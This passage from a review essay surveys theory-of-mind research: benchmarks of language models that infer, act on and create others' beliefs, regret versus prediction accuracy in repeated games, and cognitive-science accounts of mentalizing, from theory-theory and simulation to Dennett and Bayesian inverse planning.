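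When Gu's team reminded GPT-4o of its own answer about Mary's awareness and had it reason step by step, its scores rose to 93.5% for behaviour and 94.7% for judgment. The model could therefore draw the right conclusion, but usually didn't without help. In Riemer and colleagues' terms, all three questions test literal theory of mind, because the model never has to act. SimpleToM therefore shows that a model can do well on one ability within their literal category and poorly on another. It also shows why it is a mistake to treat a correct statement about a mental state as mentalizing, which requires representing that state as a cause of behaviour.

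### Acting on beliefs and changing them

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents in a simulated household could report what other agents knew and act on it. Each agent has private information and can send only a few messages, so it has to work out what its partners need to be told. The study used only tasks that agents could complete with full information, and after each run it asked them what the others knew. On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven frontier models completed any task on all three attempts. Gemini-Pro completed the task on 6.7% of its attempts but passed the questions about the other agents' knowledge on 63.3%.

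This gap partly results from how Juneja and colleagues built the test. To generate the harder half, they gave a program a set of example tasks, 90% of which models had already failed to complete. For the standard half, the figure was 80%, and the gap was sometimes reversed. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of its attempts and passed the questions on 27.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), the agent's goal is to give characters particular beliefs. For example, a model might have to make one character believe that an object is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby. The model can't talk to the characters, so it moves objects and sends characters in and out of rooms so that each one sees only what the plan requires. Some goals concern beliefs about beliefs, and some tasks combine up to three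 goals that must all hold at the end. Unlike a child taking the Sally-Anne test, who watches Sally acquire a false belief, the model has to cause the false belief.

Slater and colleagues tested six models on 600 tasks. Forty people, who had first passed two simple tasks, completed 15 tasks each using a drag-and-drop display. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the people. People's results varied less than GPT-5's when the setting changed, such as from a hospital to a wedding reception. All the models and the people succeeded more often at creating true beliefs than false ones, presumably because creating a false belief requires hiding something.

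Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story that reached the same goal and had to answer every question about the characters' beliefs correctly. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

| Model | Brought about the beliefs | Answered all the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
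| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |

Judged only by its answers, GPT-5 would rank last of these four. It passed 74 tasks only by acting and 62 only by answering. It passed both versions of 276 tasks, barely more than the 269 expected if success on one version were independent of success on the other. Its question-and-answer results were therefore of little use in predicting which beliefs it could bring about. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that models trained to act as agents may handle a problem better when it is presented as a task. The characters in these tasks always go where the model sends them, unlike real people.

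### Low regret without a model

An observer can have low regret because a fixed habit happens to suit the target. If people always put the object in the left box and leave it there, an observer that waits on the left out of habit has zero expected regret. Riemer and colleagues' measure of how much a task rewards adaptation partly guards against this, because when the measure is high, a habit that suits one target will fail against others.

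However, it doesn't exclude every simple rule. Consider a rock-paper-scissors player that repeats its move after a win and otherwise switches at random to one of the other two moves. Against a target that always plays the same move, this player soon finds the winning reply and keeps it. It gives up an average of two points over 100 rounds, or 0.02 a round, which is less than the tabular learner or any of the language models lost. Yet it keeps no record of the target's moves and predicts nothing, even though the task scores 1.0 on the measure. More varied targets would reveal this lack of prediction. If the target always plays whatever beats the player's previous move, this player wins, ties and loses equally often, while the best response wins every round.

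Riemer and colleagues can accept this result, since their definition requires no model of the target. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) defines functional theory of mind more strictly, as behaviour consistent with holding models of what others know and want, updating them, and using them to decide. But requiring only consistency is weak, because the win-repeating player's moves against a fixed target are also consistent with holding, updating and using such models.

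A rough forecast can also be enough for low regret. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, studied a repeated game of hide-and-seek in which the seeker wins a point by matching the target's choice between two actions and the hider wins one by avoiding it. The best reply depends only on which action is likelier. If the target chooses an action 90% of the time, a forecast of 55% still leads to the right move. A forecast of 49% when the true figure is 51% is much more accurate, but it leads to the wrong move and lowers the average score by 0.04 points.

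Training can also improve play without producing good forecasts. Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on past games labelled with good moves. After training, its payoffs rose in both roles against the most sophisticated of its six training opponents, but its results against some of the others were weak or adverse. In a separate check on six matches, the trained model's forecasts of opponents' actions had a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always forecasting 50%.

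Persuasion is a less artificial case. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people and OpenAI's o3 to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing selected facts about the proposals. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well if it could see what the target knew and valued. If it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well. But when the targets were human, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, and its advantage was significant when it could see the target's knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can persuade people without any reasoning about their mental states. The results fit that explanation, but they don't show that o3 didn't reason this way with human targets.

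### Good predictions and high regret

Regret can also be high when the predictions are good. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, a DeepSeek model predicted 88.9% of a tit-for-tat target's moves in the prisoner's dilemma but lost 4.79 points a round, while the tabular learner lost 0.25. Defecting earns more in the current round, but the target responds by defecting in the next. To do well, an observer has to predict how the target will react to the observer's moves and plan several rounds ahead. Prediction accuracy and regret can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether an observer has understood its target.

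*Agentic Large Language Models* suggests three possible reasons for a gap between what models report and what they do. A model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but use it only when prompted, or it may represent the relevant facts without using them to choose an action. GPT-4o recovered after a reminder, which suggests the second reason. Llama-3 lost even when the target's next move was available to it, which suggests the third.

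GPT-5.4 seems mainly to have trouble inferring another agent's beliefs. In Xie and colleagues' study, it plays against programs whose beliefs the experimenters can read exactly. On 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96.3% of the time when the experimenters supplied the true belief. In a separate test, its belief estimates were less accurate than always answering 50%. A regret score alone would not have distinguished errors in inferring beliefs from errors in acting on them.

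### Whose prediction counts?

Llama-2 70B's 96.8% prediction accuracy was measured with a prompt for the target's move, and its regret with a separate prompt for its own move. The same network answers both, but it need not use the calculation behind one answer to produce the other. Llama-2 70B learned to continue text, and it can continue a long list of rocks just by repeating the pattern. The chat versions of Llama-2, which were further trained to follow instructions, predicted less accurately than the plain versions but played better.

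Whether such a prediction is relevant depends on the claim. Llama-2 with the prediction prompt predicts this target well, which is enough for a person who wants forecasts and will make the decisions themselves. Riemer and colleagues agree that some applications need no more. If the claim is that an agent acts as it does because it has modelled the target, only a prediction that influenced the action is relevant.

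That prediction can't be reliably inferred from the action, because the win-repeating player also chooses good moves and makes no predictions. A wrong move against a single-move target loses at least one point, so the DeepSeek model's regret of 0.074 means that it made the best reply in at least 92.6% of rounds. Its stated predictions, however, were right only 63.7% of the time. Perhaps it predicted well while playing and the separate prompt failed to elicit those predictions.

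Even when a model writes a prediction just before its move, the prediction may not have caused the move, as Xie and colleagues point out. In one of their training runs, the parts of a model's answer agreed with one another more than 99% of the time, but its predictions were worse than a constant guess.

A better test is to change the prediction and see whether the action changes with it. Xie and colleagues did something similar with beliefs, giving GPT-5.4 either the opponent's true beliefs or the same beliefs in shuffled order. Its expected regret was about 0.30 points per decision lower with the true beliefs, so its choices depended on the content of the beliefs it was given. A different model, which they trained by reinforcement learning, changed its final action on 10.3% of decisions when they replaced true beliefs with shuffled ones, but its forecasts were not clearly better with the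 true beliefs. Information about a target can therefore influence an observer's actions without the observer using it correctly. The experimenters supplied the beliefs in both experiments. To run the same test on a prediction that a model makes without stating it, an experimenter would have to find and alter that prediction inside the network.

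## What cognitive science means by mentalizing

An experimenter needs to know what would count as a representation of another agent's beliefs before looking for one inside a network. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about this since Premack and Woodruff, mostly in relation to people and apes. They largely agree on several conditions for mentalizing but dispute the most demanding one, and they have very different ideas of what a mentalizing observer must contain.

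### Conditions that most accounts share

In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) define theory of mind as a causal model of how perceptions, beliefs and desires combine to produce actions and feelings. In their example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace predicts that he will go north, because seeing the truck there caused him to believe it is still there. This belief combines with his desire for lunch to produce a plan.

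Grace has to infer Harold's belief because nobody can see it. The belief differs from the facts and from what Grace believes. It also doesn't determine alone what Harold will do, because if he were avoiding the truck's owner, the same belief would keep him out of the north lot. Most accounts of mentalizing hold that mental states are unobservable, can differ from the facts and from the observer's own states, and combine to cause action.

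The last feature explains a failure in the two-box room. When an engineer reprogrammed the robot to avoid the box where it last saw the object, the tracking observer kept naming that box. An observer that represented the robot's belief and goal separately could replace only the goal once it had evidence that the goal had changed, whereas an observer with a single rule would have to learn a new one.

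Children learn that other people's mental states can differ from their own before they learn that a belief can be false. Lavelle's *Mindreading and Social Cognition* describes five tasks that the psychologist Henry Wellman used to study this, ordered by difficulty. In the first, a child who prefers cookies has to predict what someone who prefers carrots will choose. In the second, the child and another person have different beliefs about where something is, and the child never finds out who is right. The third asks whether someone who has never looked in a drawer knows what is in it. The fourth is the first that requires the child to recognise a false belief, by saying what someone will expect to find in a plaster box that really holds pencils. In the fifth, a boy hides his hurt feelings from his friends, and the child has to say both how he feels and what his face will show. Children across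 the world pass these tasks in almost the same order, from about eighteen months for the first to five or six years for the last.

### Does the observer need the idea of a representation?

Some psychologists add that the observer must represent mental states as mental states. Butterfill traces this condition to Josef Perner, who distinguished two ways of understanding a belief. An observer can connect the robot to a situation, such as the object being in the left box, or to a representation of that situation. According to Perner, only an observer that connects the robot to a representation can understand misrepresentation, in which a state is supposed to describe the real situation but describes a different one. He thought that the first way is usually enough for people, but that they need the second to understand actions based on false beliefs.

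Butterfill objects that ancient philosophers could surely have passed a false-belief test, even though they were deeply puzzled about how anyone could think something false. So either passing the test doesn't require understanding misrepresentation, or people can understand misrepresentation without an explicit idea of representation.

Butterfill takes an alternative from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared the sentences we use to identify beliefs to the numbers we use to identify temperatures. A reading of 20 degrees doesn't mean the air contains the number 20. Likewise, an observer could label the robot with the sentence "the object is in the left box" and predict its actions from that label, without supposing that the robot contains anything like a sentence. Butterfill treats Perner's and Davidson's views as testable hypotheses about how people model minds, and allows that different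 abilities may work in different ways.

Butterfill also doubts that researchers mean the same things by words such as "intention". Amanda Woodward concludes that infants understand intentions. Louis Moses thinks that children of three and younger may not yet distinguish intentions from desires, because intentions, unlike desires, have to be consistent with beliefs. Butterfill can't tell whether Woodward and Moses disagree about children or only about the word. Machine-learning researchers who borrow the word have the same problem. The Overcooked network's "intentions", such as picking up an onion, need not meet Moses's condition.

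### Theory, simulation and modules

According to Lavelle, philosophers from the late 1970s to the mid-2000s argued about how people mindread, but mostly assumed that people do it almost all the time in order to explain and predict behaviour. They also assumed that mindreading meant attributing propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case.

Theory-theorists hold that people have a theory of how mental states work. The concept of seeing, for example, gets its meaning from what causes seeing and what seeing causes. On this view, the observer must contain at least some general principles, such as "seeing leads to knowing", and use them to make inferences, but it need not be able to state them. Lavelle compares this to grammar. An English speaker knows at once that "wash my hairs" is wrong but can't look inward and find the rule. Some theory-theorists,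 including Peter Carruthers, think much of the theory is innate. Wellman thinks children are born with a sensitivity to faces, eyes and intentional movements, and learn most of the theory by weighing hypotheses against what they see.

A theory-theory observer in the two-box room would reason that the robot saw the object go into the left box, so it believes the object is there, and since it wants the object, it will go left.

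Simulation theorists, such as Alvin Goldman and Jane Heal, think that much of this theory is unnecessary because the observer already has its own decision-making process. It can pretend to have seen what the robot saw and to want what the robot wants, run that process without acting on the result, and attribute the resulting decision to the robot. The observer therefore needs a planner that accepts pretend inputs and a way to keep its own knowledge out of the pretence. If its knowledge of the move affects the simulation, it will name the box that holds the object, as three-year-olds do. Simulation also works only to the extent that the target makes decisions the way the observer does. If the observer never goes to the wrong box itself, simulation will give it no indication that the robot does so one time in ten.

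On modular accounts, a specialised and largely innate mechanism performs mindreading quickly, using little of what the observer otherwise knows. Alan Leslie's version adds a separate selection process. The mechanism produces several beliefs that Sally might have, with the true one as the default, and the child has to suppress the default to choose the false one. Three-year-olds may therefore have the concept of belief but fail the task because they lack this control. On Leslie's version, the two-box observer would need a component that produces the candidates "it believes left" and "it believes right", and a process that can reject the one that matches the facts.

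These accounts overlap, since a module could contain an innate theory, and some philosophers expect the full explanation to combine theory with simulation. In all three, the observer can name the left box by attributing a false belief. They differ about what an experimenter would find inside the observer, which might be general principles about mental states, a second use of the observer's own planner, or a separate component for other minds.

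### Tracking beliefs without representing them

Butterfill and Apperly's *Joint Action & the Emergence of Mindreading* describes a puzzle. In several experiments, one-year-olds seemed to anticipate the actions of people with false beliefs, yet three-year-olds systematically fail when asked what such a person will do. Other researchers have failed to replicate some of the infant results. In 2009, Apperly and Butterfill suggested that people may have two systems for tracking beliefs, a fast but limited one that infants already have and a flexible but slow and demanding one that develops later.

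*How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) describes "registration", which a limited system could represent instead of belief. An agent registers an object at a location if it most recently encountered the object there. An observer needs only a few principles to use registration. Actions have goals, agents can't aim at an object they have never encountered, and an action on an object succeeds only if the agent registers the object where it really is. Finally, an agent acts as if the object were where it registers it, which is enough to predict where Sally will look.

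The tracking observer could work this way. It would predict that the robot will go left because the robot registers the object in the left box. A registration can be out of date, and it combines with a goal to cause action, so it meets two of the shared conditions. Unlike a rule about fetching, it can also be used to predict what the robot will do under any goal that involves the object. But a registration may be observable, because a camera could have recorded where the robot last encountered the object. Minimal theory of mind therefore falls between a behaviour rule and full mentalizing.

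The two-box room can also show where registration fails. Suppose the object is red on one side and blue on the other, and the robot doesn't know this. It sees the red side as the object goes into the left box. Somebody moves the object to the right box while the robot is away, and when the robot returns it glimpses the blue side there. It now believes there are two objects. If its task is to fetch the red one, it will go left. But there is only one object, and the robot last encountered it on the right, so an observer that tracks only registrations will predict that the robot goes right. To predict correctly, the observer has to represent how the robot thinks of the object.

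Fast belief tracking may also involve processes people use for their own movements. In one experiment Butterfill describes, people pressed a key when they saw an object. A bystander's belief about whether the object was there affected how fast they pressed, though the belief was irrelevant to the task. Butterfill and two colleagues suspected that the participants were tracking what the bystander could do if the belief were true, and that this primed the participants' own movements. They predicted that visibly restraining the bystander would weaken the effect, and Butterfill calls their evidence so far promising.

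Some critics reject the two-system account. Carruthers argues for a single system, as Hutto (2017) notes, and others say that the minimal system is too rigid to explain what infants do. Butterfill and Apperly (2016), in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, reply that minimal mindreading is compatible with increasingly sophisticated behaviour that draws on general knowledge. However, the more the two systems interact with general knowledge, the harder it becomes to distinguish them from one flexible system. Even if the details of the proposal are wrong, it shows that full theory of mind and mere behavioural generalization are not the only options. Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, calls the choice between them "a false alternative".

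### Submentalizing

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that some apparent mentalizing comes from processes that have nothing to do with other minds, such as attention. She calls this "submentalizing". *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* (Borg, 2018) describes the best-known example. People had to say how many dots were in a picture of a room. In some pictures, a human figure faced two dots on one wall and had its back to a third. People were slower to answer "three" when the figure was there. One explanation is that they couldn't help working out what the figure saw. But Heyes found the same delay when she replaced the figure with an arrow. Presumably nobody attributes beliefs to an arrow, so it may have just drawn attention to some of the dots.

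Something similar could happen in the two-box room. If the robot faces the left box as it leaves, an observer may name that box because the robot's direction drew attention to it. This observer would still name the left box if the robot were replaced by an arrow pointing the same way. It would get the same score as the tracking observer without representing the robot's belief, or even what the robot had seen.

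Borg points out that people in the dot experiment weren't predicting anyone's actions. Even if submentalizing explains their delay, they might still attribute mental states when they try to predict what someone will do.

### People read behaviour too

Using behaviour rules does not distinguish machines from people, because people often use them too. Lavelle gives the example of a parent who has learned that a certain toy quiets the baby and hands it over without wondering what the baby wants. Borg thinks that a tennis player can predict a serve from tiny physical cues that she may not consciously notice. But the player also assumes that her opponent intends to play tennis rather than hit her with the ball. Borg thinks that people both read behaviour and attribute mental states, and that they rely on those attributions when they read behaviour.

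One of her four arguments for this concerns how people learn behaviour rules. If a man who hasn't eaten for hours leaves his food untouched, this could be evidence against the rule that hungry people eat, or for a rule that people don't eat food they dislike. To learn the right rule, an observer seems to need to know whether he likes the food.

Another argument is that a prediction can depend on what the observer knows about the individual. Karthik is sweating in his gym clothes and filling a glass with water. A behaviour rule predicts that he will drink it. But a friend who was watching television with him last night when someone on the programme recommended sugared water after exercise may predict that he will carry the glass to the sugar. Borg also argues that people often can't understand a speaker without considering the speaker's intentions. If someone passing a bakery says "Can we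 stop? I'm hungry", a listener can predict that the speaker will go in, even though the speaker hasn't mentioned buying anything.

Borg's last argument is that behaviour rules may not be simpler than attributing beliefs, even though they mention fewer kinds of thing, because an observer may need a great many of them. If ten kinds of evidence could tell the robot where the object is, and the robot's conclusion affected ten kinds of action, an observer using separate rules would need 100 links between evidence and action. An observer that linked each kind of evidence to a belief, and the belief to each kind of action, would need only 20.

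The argument from learning is weaker for machines than for people. With enough data, a system might use observable facts, such as which dishes the man has refused before, to predict that he won't eat, without grouping those dishes as things he dislikes. Language models are harder to classify because they learn from text in which people describe one another as liking, fearing and believing things. A language model can therefore follow statistical rules that include these descriptions of mental states among their cues.

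### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett has a different idea of what a target's beliefs are. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he examined systems whose behaviour can be predicted by attributing beliefs and desires to them, a method he called the intentional stance. The alternatives are the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as its designer intended. As *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains, an object counts as an intentional system if assuming that it is rational is a useful way to predict its behaviour. A thermostat, an example from *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, could qualify, but a falling stone doesn't, because attributing a desire to reach the ground adds nothing to what physics already predicts.

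Critics asked whether beliefs are then real or only useful fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered with six pictures, each made of 900 black and white dots. One program printed five black bars in every picture but added different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that the rule saves nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if nobody ever finds that description.

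The robot's behaviour contains a real pattern in this sense, despite its errors. Suppose someone wants to transmit its choices on 100 trips to a person who knows where it last saw the object each time. Listing the choices takes 100 bits if the robot goes left and right equally often. The rule "it goes where it believes the object is, nine times in ten" cuts this to about 47 bits on average (the tracking observer's log loss of 0.47 bits a trip, times 100), plus the bits needed to state the rule. But "it goes where it last saw the object" saves just as many bits, so the robot's trips alone don't favour a description in terms of beliefs. That description would save more if the same belief also explained many other things the robot did.

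Dennett's larger example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. A cell keeps its state if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. In principle, a computer built from these cells could play chess against itself. Someone could predict its future perfectly by applying the rule to each of its roughly ten trillion cells, without noticing the chess. Recognising the chess would let them predict the next move with far less work by asking which move was best, though they would sometimes be wrong because the program might play badly.

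If having a belief just means fitting a pattern of this kind, behavioural theory of mind and mentalizing differ less. There is then no separate belief behind the behaviour for a good predictor to miss. An observer likewise has a belief about the robot's belief if attributing that belief to the observer helps to predict what the observer does. Dennett also thinks that such patterns can be causes. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" would draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning explains this better than its colour or lettering.

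Even on Dennett's view, an observer can predict a target perfectly without attributing any beliefs to it. The person who calculates every cell predicts with perfect accuracy but never finds the pattern that makes the configuration a chess player.

Dennett also accepts that two observers could interpret a woman called Ella differently and both predict her well for years, each treating a different part of her behaviour as noise. They might even disagree about whether she will take her own life, and the one who is wrong about that may still have been right more often elsewhere. In some such cases, Dennett says, no deeper fact determines which beliefs are really hers. If he is right, there may be no single correct set of labels for training observers on true mental states, so Cuzzolin's doubt about such training involves more than the difficulty of measuring those states.

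Realists such as Jerry Fodor reply that a belief is a structure in the head. Fodor thought that people can predict one another by attributing beliefs because an orderly process in the brain produces their behaviour, just as the orderly program produced Dennett's bars, and noise only partly hides that order. On this view, an observer that behaves as if it represented the robot's belief is mentalizing only if it contains the right kind of structure.

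Dennett answered with another set of pictures. He started with dots clustered loosely around five positions, then repeatedly recoloured small groups of neighbouring dots to match the majority in each group. Sharp-looking bars emerged, though no step had specified an edge. Orderly behaviour therefore doesn't prove that there are equally orderly structures inside. Dennett claimed only that Fodor's realism went beyond the evidence, not that he had refuted it. Researchers have a better chance of finding out whether such structures exist in an artificial network, because they can record and alter all its internal activity.

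### Deciding whether to think about another mind

An observer that can represent beliefs still has to decide when to do so. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide mentalizing into two steps. The observer first decides whether to reason about another mind and how deeply, and then infers the answer at that depth. They write the inference as

$$P\big(Y \mid do(\text{DoM}(k)),\, X\big)$$

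where $X$ is the problem, $Y$ is the answer, and $do(\text{DoM}(k))$ means that the observer has set its "depth of mentalizing" to $k$.

In the two-box room, an observer needs to consider the robot's beliefs only after an unseen move. If the robot is trying to avoid the observer, the observer may also have to consider what the robot thinks it expects. Thinking too deeply is also a mistake. An observer that treated the ordinary robot as evasive might name the other box and be wrong nine times in ten. Wagner and colleagues cite research linking overly deep reasoning in cooperative situations to false beliefs that others mean harm. Deeper reasoning also takes people more time and effort.

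They argue that tests for language models mostly leave out the decision, because the questions make the required depth obvious. To check this, they took 100 random questions from each of two benchmarks. HiToM uses stories like the Sally-Anne test, with questions that nest up to four levels of belief. FANToM uses conversations that characters join and leave. Three models had to identify how many levels of belief each question involved, rather than answer it.

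| Model | HiToM, direct answer | HiToM, after reasoning | FANToM, direct answer | FANToM, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43% | 45% | 52% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 100% | 86% | 92% |

The scores were identical whether or not the models saw the story. By comparison, earlier studies found that GPT-3.5-turbo answered 31.5% of HiToM's questions correctly and GPT-4 59%. On FANToM's belief questions, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 10.1%. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of these benchmarks lies in the inference, not in deciding how deeply to think.

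The identical scores are good evidence that the wording of the questions reveals the depth. "What does John think that Mary thinks?" has two levels, which a model can work out by counting verbs. The comparison with the answer scores is weaker, because naming the number of levels involves fewer options than many of the original questions, and only GPT-3.5-turbo has both kinds of score. The check also doesn't show that these models, all from 2024 or earlier, would choose the right depth without being asked about it. GPT-4o often failed to do so in SimpleToM's stories, such as the one about the mouldy crisps.

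### Using a model of a mind to change it

Ho and colleagues think that researchers have paid too much attention to prediction. They compare this emphasis to saying that a theory of cooking is mainly useful for guessing what will come out of the kitchen. By watching Harold, Grace could have learned that when he wants Lebanese food, he goes to the last place he saw the truck. With that rule, she could have predicted his walk to the north lot and passed a false-belief test without representing any causes. But suppose she wants him to find the truck.

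Harold uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, so his use of that door reliably predicts where he will eat. But if Grace persuades him to leave by the south door today, he will still turn north, because he believes the truck is to the north. If she tells him to look out of the south window, he will see the truck and change his mind. To choose between these plans, Grace has to know which facts about Harold cause his choice and which merely accompany it, and the accuracy of her predictions doesn't test whether she knows this.

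The example shows that planning requires knowledge of causes, but the causes need not be mental. Grace could also decide to direct Harold to the window by using a rule that seeing the truck somewhere makes him go there. A second example is harder to explain with such a rule. Grace now wants to send Harold to the truck without revealing its location to Luke, who shares their office. She announces that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men will believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he will go. If neither man has been in this situation before, Grace can't predict what will happen from what they did last time, but she can work it out by combining the new belief with a desire that only Harold has.

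Ho and colleagues don't think that people always plan like this. Grace might repeat a turn of phrase because Harold has smiled at it before, without any model of why he smiles. Such habits can help her influence people but don't let her predict what they will do next, while a purely statistical predictor can't select an action. A causal model of mental states can be used both to predict what people will do and to select actions that influence them. It takes more computation and is most useful in unfamiliar situations. Slater and colleagues tested this kind of planning by having models move objects and characters around to create beliefs.

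Teaching also involves changing beliefs. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues describe, people moved around a grid in which some squares carried a penalty. They took different routes when showing a learner which squares to avoid than when just doing the task. To plan a demonstration, a teacher needs a model of both the grid and what the learner will infer from each move. People also use their understanding of minds to comfort others, choose tactful words, and make a good impression.

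An observer can explain or morally judge an action without predicting anything. Lavelle notes that early researchers tended to assume that anyone who could predict an action could also explain it, but an animal can predict an attack and flee without knowing why the attacker is angry. People sometimes judge actions by fixed rules, such as a speed limit, without considering the person's mind. But if Harold goes looking for a free T-shirt and finds none, his opinion of Grace depends on whether he thinks she lied to help him find lunch or to play a trick on him.

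## Computational definitions of mentalizing and their limits

Grace predicted Harold's walk from his beliefs and desires. An observer who has seen only the walk can work backward to the beliefs and desires that would have produced it. Researchers call this inverse planning. Its Bayesian form, Bayesian theory of mind, makes mentalizing precise enough to calculate. The observer uses a model of how beliefs and goals cause actions to work out how probable each belief and goal is, given the actions.

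### Inverse planning in the two-box room

Suppose the robot has watched the object go into the left box, and someone moves it to the right box just as the robot is leaving. The observer can't tell whether the robot saw the move. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each thing the robot might believe or want. Here it gives even odds that the robot saw the move and assumes that the robot wants the object.

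The observer also needs a model of how the robot's beliefs depend on what it perceives. In the usual formula, which Cuzzolin also cites, a robot at position $x_t$ that perceives $o_t$ updates its belief that the room is in state $y$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(y) \propto P(o_t \mid x_t, y)\, b_{t-1}(y)$$

A robot with a clear view becomes certain which box holds the object. If a robot starts with no idea where the object is, and its blurred camera reports the correct box three times in four, it will be 75% sure after one report.

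Then the observer needs a rule that connects beliefs and goals to actions. Most models assume noisily rational choice, in which the target usually does what looks best to it but sometimes does something else:

$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a;\,b,\,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a';\,b,\,g)}}$$

Here $U(a; b, g)$ is the reward that a target with belief $b$ and goal $g$ expects from action $a$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the target picks the better action. When $\beta$ is zero, the target chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches perfect rationality. If finding the object is worth 1 and opening the empty box is worth 0, then with a $\beta$ of about 2.2, a robot that is certain that a box holds the object opens that box 90% of the time, as before. With the same $\beta$, a robot that is 75% sure of a box opens it 75% of the time.

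When the robot returns and goes left, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{did not see} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

The probability that the robot missed the move has risen from 50% to 90%. The result depends on the prior. An observer that was 95% sure the robot had seen the move would now think there was only a 32% chance that the robot had missed it, and would explain the trip to the left as a random error.

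An observer with a behaviour rule could make the same calculation, but inverse planning keeps belief and goal as separate variables, so it still works if the robot has a different goal.

### Harold's first lunch

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested whether people's judgments follow this calculation. Participants watched animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots and three kinds of food truck. At first, a building hid the far spot from the student. In one kind of scene, he walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and turns back to the Korean one. Participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had expected to find round the corner.

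Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and hoped to find a Mexican truck in the hidden spot. That truck never appears in the scene, so an observer that only counted where he ate would conclude that he likes Korean food best. The Bayesian model reaches the same conclusion as most people because a student who preferred Korean food would have had no reason to keep walking.

Across many such scenes, the model's ratings closely matched people's average ratings, more so for desires than for beliefs. It did better than a version that gave the student only true beliefs, a version that ignored the effort of walking, and predictions based on simple cues from his movement. This is good evidence about how people attribute mental states, but it can't show that the attributions were right, because the student was an animation and had no beliefs.

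### Models that contain models

The student in these scenes ignores whoever is watching him. A target in a game may instead be modelling the observer, which inverse planning in this simple form leaves out. The interactive POMDPs of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cover this case. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which an agent can't see the full state of the world and has to act on probabilities. In the interactive version, observer $i$ has probabilities over the physical state and over possible models of target $j$:

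$$IS_i = S \times M_j$$

An intentional model in $M_j$ consists of a belief and a "frame". The frame specifies the target's possible actions and observations, its reward function, how it thinks the world works, and what it counts as an optimal choice. The observer uses this model to predict the target's actions by solving the target's planning problem. A subintentional model gives action probabilities without a belief or frame. The target's belief can include models of the observer, which can in turn include models of the target, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this regress by fixing the number of levels, and an agent at the lowest level has beliefs only about the physical world.

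This definition of mentalizing has content, since it excludes an observer whose $M_j$ includes only subintentional models, however well that observer predicts. But the intentional models assume exact optimisation, which is a problem in the two-box room. A perfectly rational robot that wants the object and believes it is on the left goes left every time. The observer could reproduce the robot's 90% by giving the rational model a weight of 0.8 and a subintentional model that picks a box at random a weight of 0.2, since $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. The first time the robot goes to the other box, however, Bayes' rule permanently reduces the rational model's weight to zero, and from then on the observer gives each box a probability of 0.5. To keep attributing beliefs to a target that errs, the observer needs some noise in the rational model itself.

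### Using one's own policy as the model

Simulation theory suggests a cheaper source for the model of the target, namely the observer's own way of deciding. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) turned this into an algorithm in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents play a game in which the rewards depend on both agents' goals, and each knows only its own. The observer's policy is a neural network $f$ that takes the state of the game, its own goal $z_{\text{self}}$, and an estimate $\tilde z_{\text{other}}$ of the other player's goal:

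$$f(s_{\text{self}},\, z_{\text{self}},\, \tilde z_{\text{other}})$$

To predict the other player, the observer runs the same network from that player's position and swaps the goals:

$$f(s_{\text{other}},\, \tilde z_{\text{other}},\, z_{\text{self}})$$

The observer then compares its prediction with the other player's action and adjusts $\tilde z_{\text{other}}$ to make that action more probable, without changing the network's weights. In effect, it infers which goal would have made it act the same way. Raileanu and colleagues found that agents learned better policies with these estimates in three games, including cooperative and adversarial ones.

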